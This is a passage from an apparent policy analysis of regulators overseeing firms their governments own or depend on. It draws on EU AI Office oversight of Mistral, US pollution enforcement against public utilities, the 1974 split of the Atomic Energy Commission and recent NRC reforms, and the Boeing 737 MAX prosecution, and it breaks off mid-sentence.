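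The French state is a shareholder in Mistral, but the EU's AI Office regulates the company's models. If the AI Office found a serious flaw in a new Mistral model and wanted to delay it, a French minister could telephone the commissioner in charge, but could not dismiss the official handling the case, cut the office's budget or move the file to a friendlier department, as the Pentagon did with its assessment of Anthropic. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government. Because one office supervises Mistral, OpenAI and Google under the same rules, outsiders can compare how it treats them.

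There is some evidence that EU officials do not simply follow their home governments. Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister and the commissioner responsible for the Act in 2023, supported binding rules for the most powerful models while the French government opposed them. The AI Office has had its full powers for only a few months, so there is little enforcement record to judge it by.

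The separation is incomplete. France votes on the laws that the AI Office applies and can seek changes to them. The AI Office is also part of a Commission that funds AI companies. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, including many by their own governments. If France Travail used a Mistral model to rank job applicants, the Act would class the system as high-risk, and French authorities would check a French agency's use of a product from a company that the French state partly owns.

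### The code of practice and the 2026 funding round

The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign, while Meta refused. A week earlier, Mensch had joined dozens of European chief executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The two decisions are compatible because signing gives companies a simpler way to show compliance with duties that apply anyway. The code resembles what the three governments had asked for in 2023, except that companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

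In November 2025 France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The next day the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so it offered Mistral little relief as a developer. Mistral's customers would gain more, including public agencies that want to use AI to hire staff or decide on benefits. Germany again supported the French position, although it had no known stake in Mistral.

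Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double that of the year before. Samsung led the round and Bpifrance took part again, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Investors received about 14% of the company in the round, so Bpifrance's percentage stake fell unless the bank invested in proportion to its existing stake. Mistral named the investors but did not disclose how much each paid.

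One of the two co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion and which the Commission set up to keep large European technology companies from having to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, which partly separates the investment from the officials who supervise Mistral's models. Luxembourg also bought shares. Its central administration already uses Mistral's products under framework contracts, so a second member state now owns part of the company, buys from it and votes on changes to the AI Act.

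## Government-owned utilities under US pollution law

The EU's AI Office has almost no enforcement record yet, but American pollution regulators have decades of records on publicly and privately owned facilities that must follow the same rules. Researchers can use these records to check whether regulators go easier on the public ones. Cities, states and the federal government own power stations, hospitals, waterworks and sewage plants, and private companies run the same kinds of facility. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the pollution limits, and state agencies do much of the daily enforcement.

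### Governments as polluters

*Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), written for the research institute Resources for the Future, collected the EPA's figures on government pollution. Governments had the worst record under the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities may discharge into rivers and lakes. In the 1998 fiscal year, 34% of major discharge sites owned by local governments spent at least one quarter in "significant noncompliance", compared with 29% of private ones. The gap was wider among minor sites, at 26% and 11%. However, most of the public sites were sewage plants, and sewage is harder to control than the waste from many factories.

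In drinking water, by contrast, about 13% of private community systems were in significant noncompliance, compared with 10% of those owned by local governments. Davies and Probst thought this was mainly because public systems are larger and can afford more expertise. In hazardous waste, governments owned nearly 13% of the treatment and disposal facilities and made up about 12% of the serious violators. The federal nuclear weapons sites, whose operators had long refused to accept outside waste rules, were the country's worst hazardous waste problem.

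Davies and Probst warned that the data were poor. Raw percentages also cannot separate the effect of ownership from those of size, age and type of work.

### The Konisky and Teodoro study

The best statistical evidence comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2015). They used EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people each under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They chose power plants and hospitals because public and private ones do much the same work. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

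They estimated violations with this model:

V_it = α + β₁G_i + β₂F_i + β₃P_i,t−1 + β₄V_i,t−1 + year effect + state effect + ε_it

V_it is the violation record of facility i in year t, and G_i is 1 if a government owns the facility and 0 if a private company does. F_i covers the facility's characteristics and its surroundings. For air pollution, these include whether it is a major source, a power plant or a hospital. For water, they include the utility's size, age and source of supply. Both versions add the county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. P_i,t−1 measures the previous year's inspections and penalties, and V_i,t−1 the previous year's violations. The year and state effects absorb national trends and lasting differences between states. The coefficient β₁ measures the remaining gap in violations between public and private facilities that are similar in these respects.

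A second model had the same structure but took enforcement as its outcome, and included only facilities that had broken the rules. The two models gave these results:

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Relative difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance, Clean Air Act | +1 percentage point | +9% | Yes |
| High-priority violator, Clean Air Act | +1 percentage point | +20% | Yes |
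| Health violations per year, drinking water | +0.02 | +14% | Yes |
| Monitoring violations per year, drinking water | +0.18 | +29% | Yes |
| Violator receives any sanction, Clean Air Act | Almost no difference | −1% | No |
| Violator receives a fine, Clean Air Act | −5 percentage points | −20% | Yes |
| Violator faces formal enforcement, drinking water | −3 percentage points | Not reported | No |

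Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. About 5% of the plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so a 20% increase means about one more violator per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to all large sources, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence that regulators are lenient toward public facilities is weaker than the evidence that those facilities break more rules. Regulators sanctioned public and private air polluters about equally often, and the clear difference was in fines. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in formal action against water utilities also matters, because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. Complete data remove sampling error, but regulators' decisions still vary by chance. If ownership made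 no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

Regulators can fine public facilities less often and still protect the public equally well. If a regulator orders a city hospital to repair its boiler but does not fine it, the hospital has more money for the repair. Forgoing the fine would be a bigger problem if the hospital ignored the order, and the higher rate of serious violations at public facilities suggests that some do keep breaking the rules.

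### Why fines may work less well on governments

Konisky and Teodoro explain both results through the costs that each side faces. In symbols, a facility obeys a rule when

D + I < p × F + R

where D is the direct cost of complying, I is the cost of obtaining the money, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the business the facility loses if people learn of the violation. They assume that D and F are the same for public and private facilities. But I is higher for a public manager, who may need elected officials to approve higher water bills or taxes, while a private company can often pass the cost on to customers. R is lower because a public utility seldom has competitors or shareholders. The chance of a penalty, p, is also lower, since the regulator has its own reasons to hold back.

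A regulator weighs the harm of tolerating a violation against the drawbacks of punishing it. When it fines a public body, the public it protects pays the fine, and it can rarely threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies who can overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted the dam.

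Davies and Probst describe a similar case from 1999. After a penalty against an Army base in his state, Alaska senator Ted Stevens got Congress to bar the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties that Congress had not specifically approved. Davies and Probst also noticed that federal officials sometimes called another agency "we" or "us" in interviews. They suspected that this sense of kinship mattered but thought nobody could measure how much.

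### Evidence that points the other way

Earnhart and Jacobson (2025), in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found that government-owned facilities committed fewer violations of the Clean Water Act after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant change. The study followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states, month by month from 1997 to 2016. One would expect the opposite pattern if fines had less effect on public bodies.

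One possible reason is that officials care more about embarrassment or public service than the cost model allows for. Another is that the penalties were too small to matter to a private company. The evidence of no effect among private facilities is weaker than the evidence of an effect among public ones, because a modest improvement could go undetected.

Earnhart and Jacobson also found that regulators were not uniformly lenient towards governments. They took action more often against city sewage plants than against private facilities, and less often against other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants. Regulators may have been responding to the violations, since the sewage plants exceeded their discharge limits more than private facilities did, and the other government facilities exceeded theirs less.

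Studies disagree about whether public water systems miss more tests than private ones. In *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020) used more than two million violation records and found that public systems committed more health violations but fewer monitoring violations. They suggest that some private systems skip tests to avoid discovering a contaminant that would be expensive to remove. Skipping tests is tempting because states issued administrative orders for only 4% of monitoring violations, compared with about 9% of violations of contaminant limits. If private systems do this, some of the extra health violations at public systems reflect better testing. But better testing cannot explain Konisky and Teodoro's results for larger utilities, where public ones had more health violations and also missed more tests.

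All these studies compare facilities that may differ in ways nobody recorded. For example, private companies may avoid towns with old pipes, leaving the hardest cases to governments. In *Privatization and Quality*, Sorensen Montoya (2024) reduced this problem by tracking city water systems in four states and comparing those bought by private companies with similar ones that stayed public. After a sale, systems had about 1.4 fewer violations, a large drop given the sample average of 1.17. An index of contaminants in the water also fell by 20%, so the improvement was not only in reporting.

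This is good evidence that something about public ownership was holding these systems back. But the buyers were often large companies with more experts, and a sale changes management and funding as well as ownership, so the evidence cannot show whether regulators had been lenient. Konisky warned against treating his results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

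### When owner and regulator are the same government

Most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data belonged to a different government from the one that set the rules. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while the EPA and the states enforced the law. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a government regulates its own property. Only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal. When Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government, the enforcement results were mixed.

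An older study, Brown's doctoral thesis *Environmental regulatory enforcement* (1994), comes closer to that situation. It examined enforcement against wastewater facilities that had broken the rules in 1990. Public ownership in general was associated with only slightly less enforcement, but the link was much stronger for federal ownership. Some of this may reflect regulators' attention to industries they considered especially dangerous.

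Federal agencies also have legal protection that cities lack. The Justice Department represents most of them in court and has long argued that only the president may settle disputes within the executive branch, so the EPA cannot sue another department. The EPA can still order federal facilities to comply and fine them under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, but not under the Clean Water Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026).

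In fiscal year 2025, the EPA settled with the Army over drinking water in Hawaii and reached a compliance agreement with the Forest Service over sewage at two campgrounds in Virginia. *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists no fine in either case, although the EPA had the power to fine the Army. The agreements may still have been effective, since the Forest Service must replace its outdated equipment.

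The EPA has sometimes been willing to confront a federal owner, and in the case of the TVA the obstacle was the law rather than a lenient regulator. The EPA ordered the TVA to comply with the Clean Air Act, but an appeals court held that the order had no legal effect. The Department of Justice asked in a petition to the Supreme Court whether courts could hear a dispute between two agencies whose leaders both serve at the president's pleasure.

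### From public utilities to small stakes in AI firms

A city that owns a waterworks pays for its repairs and answers for its failures, but a government with 5% of an AI company does neither, and the company can raise money without asking voters. A fine on a federal agency only moves money from one part of the government to another. If the federal government held 5% of OpenAI and fined it $100 million, however, the Treasury would collect $100 million and the government's shares would lose about $5 million in value. The reasons for leniency that also apply to AI companies are political, such as the company's access to powerful allies and the government's dependence on its services.

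Research on Chinese apps is closer to the case of a small state stake. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance*, tracked the security of the most downloaded apps before and after China's Cybersecurity Law. Firms with strong state ties fixed security loopholes quickly, but firms with weak ties complied less than purely private ones. A weak tie may give a firm some protection without giving the state enough control to make it obey. But this result concerns firms' behaviour, and a firm can be slow to comply even if its regulator is strict.

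American firms can benefit from political access even when the state owns no shares in them. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* compares companies under the Clean Air Act. The EPA investigated politically connected firms about as often as others but penalized them less often and imposed smaller fines. Similarly, regulators sanctioned public power plants and hospitals about as often as private ones but fined them less.

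Private citizens can sue polluters under the Clean Air Act when regulators do not act. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and environmental groups have used this power to sue Elon Musk's AI company xAI in Mississippi. In 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI and argued for the first time that it can end such lawsuits, according to E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*. The argument could extend to other environmental, antitrust and civil rights laws, so the department may be seeking control over enforcement in general more than trying to favour one company. If courts accept the argument, a government reluctant to enforce the law against an AI firm could also stop others from doing so.

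## The Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

For twenty years, the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. It made the material for American nuclear weapons, paid for reactor research, encouraged utilities to build nuclear power stations and licensed the stations they built. It owned no shares in the utilities, but it had an interest in the success of a technology it had largely created. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975.

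The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened atomic energy to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. According to the NRC's *History*, the agency's regulators had to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth. One commissioner feared in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The two duties clashed almost at once, over a reactor called Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's panel of independent experts, found too little information to conclude that the reactor was safe to run. The AEC withheld the panel's report from its congressional overseers and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports nuclear power. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already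 agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the safety review was unfinished. The AEC then granted the construction permit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) reports that two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within a minute or so or the fuel will melt. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold any radioactive material that escaped. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that in the much larger reactors then on order, a melting core might break through the shell. Emergency cooling became the public's main protection, but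 nobody had tested it at anything near full size.

The AEC had been slow to pay for such tests. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research. Some safety money went to the AEC's favourite project, the fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns.

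In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core, let its water escape and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core, according to the NRC's account. The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, so the tests could not show that a real system would fail. But they contradicted the computer programs the AEC used to judge real systems.

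The results came while utilities were pressing for faster licences and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, at first even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. According to the NRC, these would force some plants to run at lower power. But *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter that sides with the AEC's opponents, reports that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet them.

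The AEC's specialists had already objected. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed reactor systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, wrote on 1 June that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. At Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the channels through which emergency water must flow. The AEC cancelled funding for these experiments that June, and William Cottrell, the laboratory's head of nuclear safety research, wrote back, "We are astounded."

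### What the hearings revealed

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicised the Idaho results in July 1971 and began to challenge individual licences. To avoid having the same argument at every plant, the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties who worked with the physicist Henry Kendall, was one of the questioners for the AEC's opponents. Ford and Kendall (1974) record that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The AEC refused to let its opponents summon documents or witnesses, but it released most of the internal memos they wanted after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

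Rosen testified that the AEC was disregarding the advice of probably most of its knowledgeable staff. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". Norman Lauben, a scientist who had served on the task force that wrote them, said that systems that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown if one variable in the computer programs were 20% lower, which was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman disagreed, then admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the matter better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations.

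Milton Shaw directed reactor development at the AEC and also controlled its safety research. Ford and Kendall's lawyer asked him whether his office censored the Idaho laboratory's reports, and he accepted the word "censored", explaining that reports should not speculate. Curtis Haire, who ran the laboratory's safety programme for a contractor, testified the next day that Shaw's office was inhibiting open discussion to avoid public questions about safety.

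Rosen lost his job just as the hearings began and moved to an advisory position, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his post after he testified, though officials denied any reprisal. The AEC's lawyers had also accidentally given Ford a list of hints for witnesses, including "Never disagree with established policy." But the new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, telephoned the director of the Oak Ridge laboratory to ask that its scientists give their views without reservation.

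The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. In autumn 1972, before the hearings ended, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead and license 17 plants. The final rule of December 1973 made revisions that the NRC calls small but important. The AEC's regulatory staff had proposed most of them and thought that some reactors might have to cut their power by up to 20%. Most of the manufacturers had asked for weaker criteria.

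The hearings had revealed that specialists objected in writing and were overruled by their superiors. This is more direct evidence of a conflict of interest than a gap in fines, but it does not show that the AEC's leaders thought the reactors were dangerous. They expected to resolve the technical questions soon, and tests that began in 1978 on a larger reactor in Idaho showed that emergency cooling worked better than the licensing calculations had assumed. The AEC's optimism about the equipment was broadly right, but in 1971 the agency had no experimental results to support it and had just stopped funding some of the relevant experiments.

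### What the 1974 Act separated

The AEC tried a smaller separation first. In May 1973 its next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who soon resigned. The same commissioners were still in charge of both promotion and licensing.

The idea of splitting the agency was almost as old as the 1954 law, and it gained support from both sides of the nuclear debate. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency because he hoped, after the Arab oil embargo, that it would license plants faster. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A later treaty on nuclear safety asks member states to make a similar separation.

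| Task | Before 1975 | After 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing civilian power reactors | AEC | NRC |
| Reactor research and promotion | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration, then the Department of Energy from 1977 |
| Making nuclear weapons material | AEC | The same two bodies in turn |
| Judging safety at weapons sites | AEC | The same two bodies, with advice from an outside board after 1988 |

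The weapons sites stayed outside the NRC's authority. At Hanford in Washington state, Savannah River in South Carolina and Rocky Flats in Colorado, the Energy Department set production targets for its contractors and judged whether they were working safely. It also resisted outside waste rules until a federal court ruled in 1984 that the hazardous waste law applied at Oak Ridge.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the department shut Hanford's last production reactor, which lacked the kind of containment dome that civilian plants must have. The Savannah River reactors stopped in 1988 because of safety problems. In June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, where the department's contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Cleaning up the whole weapons complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

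The weapons sites are only a rough guide to what would have happened to civilian reactors without the split. Much of the contamination dates from the 1940s to the 1960s, when the country was racing to build bombs, and secrecy would have hampered any inspector. Still, the problems of the 1980s came to light largely through courts, police and Congress, all outside the department.

Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body of five experts. It can investigate the weapons sites and send public recommendations to the energy secretary, who must answer them. But it can't license a site, fine a contractor or order a shutdown. In 2018 the Energy Department ordered limits on the board's access to its sites and information, and Congress then strengthened the board's legal right to both.

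### Whether licensing became stricter

If the split had made licensing stricter, the change should appear in about 1975, but delays had been growing for years by then. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues, who work for a nonprofit that promotes energy innovation. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff grew by half. In 1971 a court ordered the AEC to study the environmental effects of each plant, which added about two years to pending decisions. Construction costs also began to climb steeply in the 1970s.

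The early NRC behaved much like the AEC's regulatory staff, many of whom it had inherited. It concentrated on equipment and left the running of plants to their owners. But the commission now had final legal authority over safety, so nobody responsible for promoting reactors could overrule it. This must have mattered in some cases, but regulation did not become visibly stricter.

The jump came after March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of a reactor's core melted. The emergency cooling system, which had been the subject of the hearings, started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. A presidential inquiry found that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" persisted in the NRC four years after the split.

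The NRC then stationed resident inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and stopped issuing new operating licences until February 1980. It imposed eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The first reactor at Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its permit in 1974 and its licence 13 years later, in 1987. The AEC issued both construction permits, so a change in who approved construction can't explain the longer wait. New safety rules may have contributed, but utilities also slowed projects when demand for electricity weakened or money ran short.

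The accident at Three Mile Island therefore explains more of the strictness than the split does. The split may still have affected how regulators responded, because an agency that also promoted reactors would have had a reason to treat the accident as one operator's mistake. There is no way to observe how the AEC would have reacted.

### The case that the NRC became too strict

A regulator that is blamed only for accidents may ban things that are worth having. Tighter rules reduce the expected harm from accidents, but they increase the harm from not building reactors, such as more expensive electricity and smoke from the coal plants built instead. The public does best when the total of these two harms is as small as possible. An agency blamed only for accidents will keep tightening its rules even after they do more harm than they prevent. An agency that wants reactors built has the opposite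 bias and will stop tightening too soon. On this view, when Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it replaced a bias toward too little regulation with a bias toward too much.

President Trump made this case in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the commission of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. He also objected that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

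The NRC was already the regulator during the last few years of the productive period, so those figures do not show that the decline began with the split. Utilities also placed no new orders for decades after 1978, which left regulators with no new proposals to approve. Interest later revived, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Cheap shale gas and weak demand then made most of these projects unattractive, although Longstreth and colleagues also blame security requirements and regulatory practices for adding costs.

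The NRC does lose something when reactors go unbuilt. It hired about a third more staff for the expected boom of the 2000s and had to shrink when the boom failed. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it adopted rules based on measured risk. The commission suspended its inspection system and replaced it in 2000 with one that grades problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a prominent critic of nuclear safety liked the change. A year before Domenici's threat, government auditors had faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants.

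### The 2025 order and the reactors authorised elsewhere

The 1974 Act remains in force, and in the early 1980s both the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them, as Wellock and Boyle recount. But officials can weaken a separation without merging the agencies again. Congress took a step in that direction with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to ensure that its work does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. In January 2025 the commission adopted a new mission statement that includes "enabling" the use of civilian nuclear technology.

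Trump's order went further. It says the commission's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, and requires staff cuts outside areas such as reactor licensing. The NRC had to rewrite its rules within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025, though the law on removing commissioners was in dispute.

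Some of the new rules affect safeguards that mattered in the 1970s. The ACRS had warned about Fermi 1 and had urged realistic tests of emergency cooling for years. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the committee's reviews to significant safety questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar, since reviewing familiar designs leaves the experts less time for new ones. But the cooling problem arose in larger versions of a familiar design. It might still qualify today as an "emerging safety issue" if somebody recognised it early enough.

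The NRC also set a target of about a year for most contested hearings and about six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin before the commission's staff have finished their technical review. The licensing standards have not changed. Most disputes are much smaller than the one over emergency cooling, and long delays are expensive. But opponents who have to find internal doubts in the documents, as Ford and Kendall did, will have less time.

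The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, has begun to authorise private companies' test reactors without an NRC licence. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects, and Trump wanted three reactors to achieve criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 in Idaho was the first to do so, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced by the deadline that a fourth had done so. Oklo's test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, far from the department's own laboratories, followed in August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

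In this programme the department selects the companies, works to a political deadline and judges whether the reactors are safe. Congress ended this arrangement for commercial reactors in 1974. The danger is much smaller here, because a test at almost no power creates very little radioactive material. It is unclear how much weight the department's approval will carry when the same companies want to sell electricity.

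In his order, Trump told the NRC to look only at new risks, not those that the Energy Department or the Pentagon had already addressed. The commission's more cautious final rule of October 2026 lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation as evidence, but they must show how it meets the commission's requirements and account for any change in design, site or hazards. The NRC therefore keeps the final decision, though its staff will often start from safety analysis that an agency promoting the reactor has already accepted.

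### The Westinghouse arrangement

In October 2025 the government added a financial interest in Westinghouse, which designs the AP1000, the only large reactor that American utilities have recently built. Westinghouse belongs to the investment firm Brookfield and the uranium company Cameco. Under the terms the owners announced, the government would arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors and help with their permits. In return it would receive 20% of whatever Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse paid out $30 billion, the government would receive 20% of $12.5 billion, or $2.5 billion. If the company's expected value was high enough, the government could also require it to list on the stock market, and the government could receive its share as stock.

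The right takes effect only after the government commits to the $80 billion of construction, so it would become an investor by acting as a customer. Delays to the reactors would then be a much larger worry than the $2.5 billion. The promise to help with permits is also more explicit than anything in the Intel deal, since one part of the government has agreed to help a company get approvals that another part must give.

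The NRC has already certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design but still has to decide on sites, construction and operation. Rivals such as TerraPower and GE Vernova Hitachi also need its approval. Unlike the officials who review AI models in Washington, the commission publishes its requirements, schedules and safety evaluations, so outsiders will be able to see whether Westinghouse's projects get easier treatment than its rivals' projects.

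## Boeing: safety enforcement against a major defence supplier

Like the AEC, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, once had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress removed promotion from its mission in 1996. But the FAA still belongs to a government that depends on Boeing, the largest manufacturer the agency regulates, because Boeing also makes fighters, tankers and helicopters for the Defense Department.

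Boeing gets much of its military work without competition because only Boeing can do certain work on its own aircraft, according to Airport Technology. US government contracts brought in 37% of the company's revenue in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), or about $29 billion. When Boeing breaks criminal law, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The FAA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department have separate staff and duties, but all answer to a president who needs Boeing's weapons.

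### Checks that Boeing carries out for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve designs and tests on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has had an "organisation designation authorisation", under which a unit of its own staff can certify much of its work. Boeing pays these employees, but they act for the FAA in this role. The FAA retains approval of items it considers new or risky. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

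The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. The company later made MCAS more powerful and let it act at low speeds. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, and an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. House of Representatives investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

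Deception also undermined a decision the FAA had kept for itself, about how much new training 737 pilots would need. Boeing employees gave the FAA officials responsible incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused both crashes, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit appeals ruling in the criminal case.

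The FAA's delegation of safety work to Boeing is weak evidence that military dependence softened oversight, because the FAA also delegates to manufacturers with little defence business. Congress tightened the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019 and did all of these inspections until September 2025, when it and Boeing began doing them in alternate weeks.

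### The criminal case

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company. Prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. Boeing admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. Another $500 million went to victims' families. The remaining $1.77 billion, about 70% of the total, compensated the airlines that had bought the aircraft, many of which had claims against Boeing anyway.

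Two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud, a step prosecutors rarely take. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years' probation and accept an independent monitor (Radical Compliance, *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement*). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor and partly because diversity would have been a factor in that choice.

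O'Connor set a trial for June 2025, but in May the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing again admitted the offence and agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including a new penalty of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own compliance and safety programmes. The $455 million counted spending since July 2024, so Boeing had probably spent some of it already. The company would choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that favours free enterprise, wrote that such an agreement is "as good as it gets for a corporate target", short of the department dropping the matter altogether.

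Judge O'Connor granted the department's motion to dismiss the charge on 6 November 2025, although he disagreed with it. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He could refuse the motion only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, and he found that they had not. Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and it refused a rehearing in May.

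The Pentagon went on buying from Boeing throughout:

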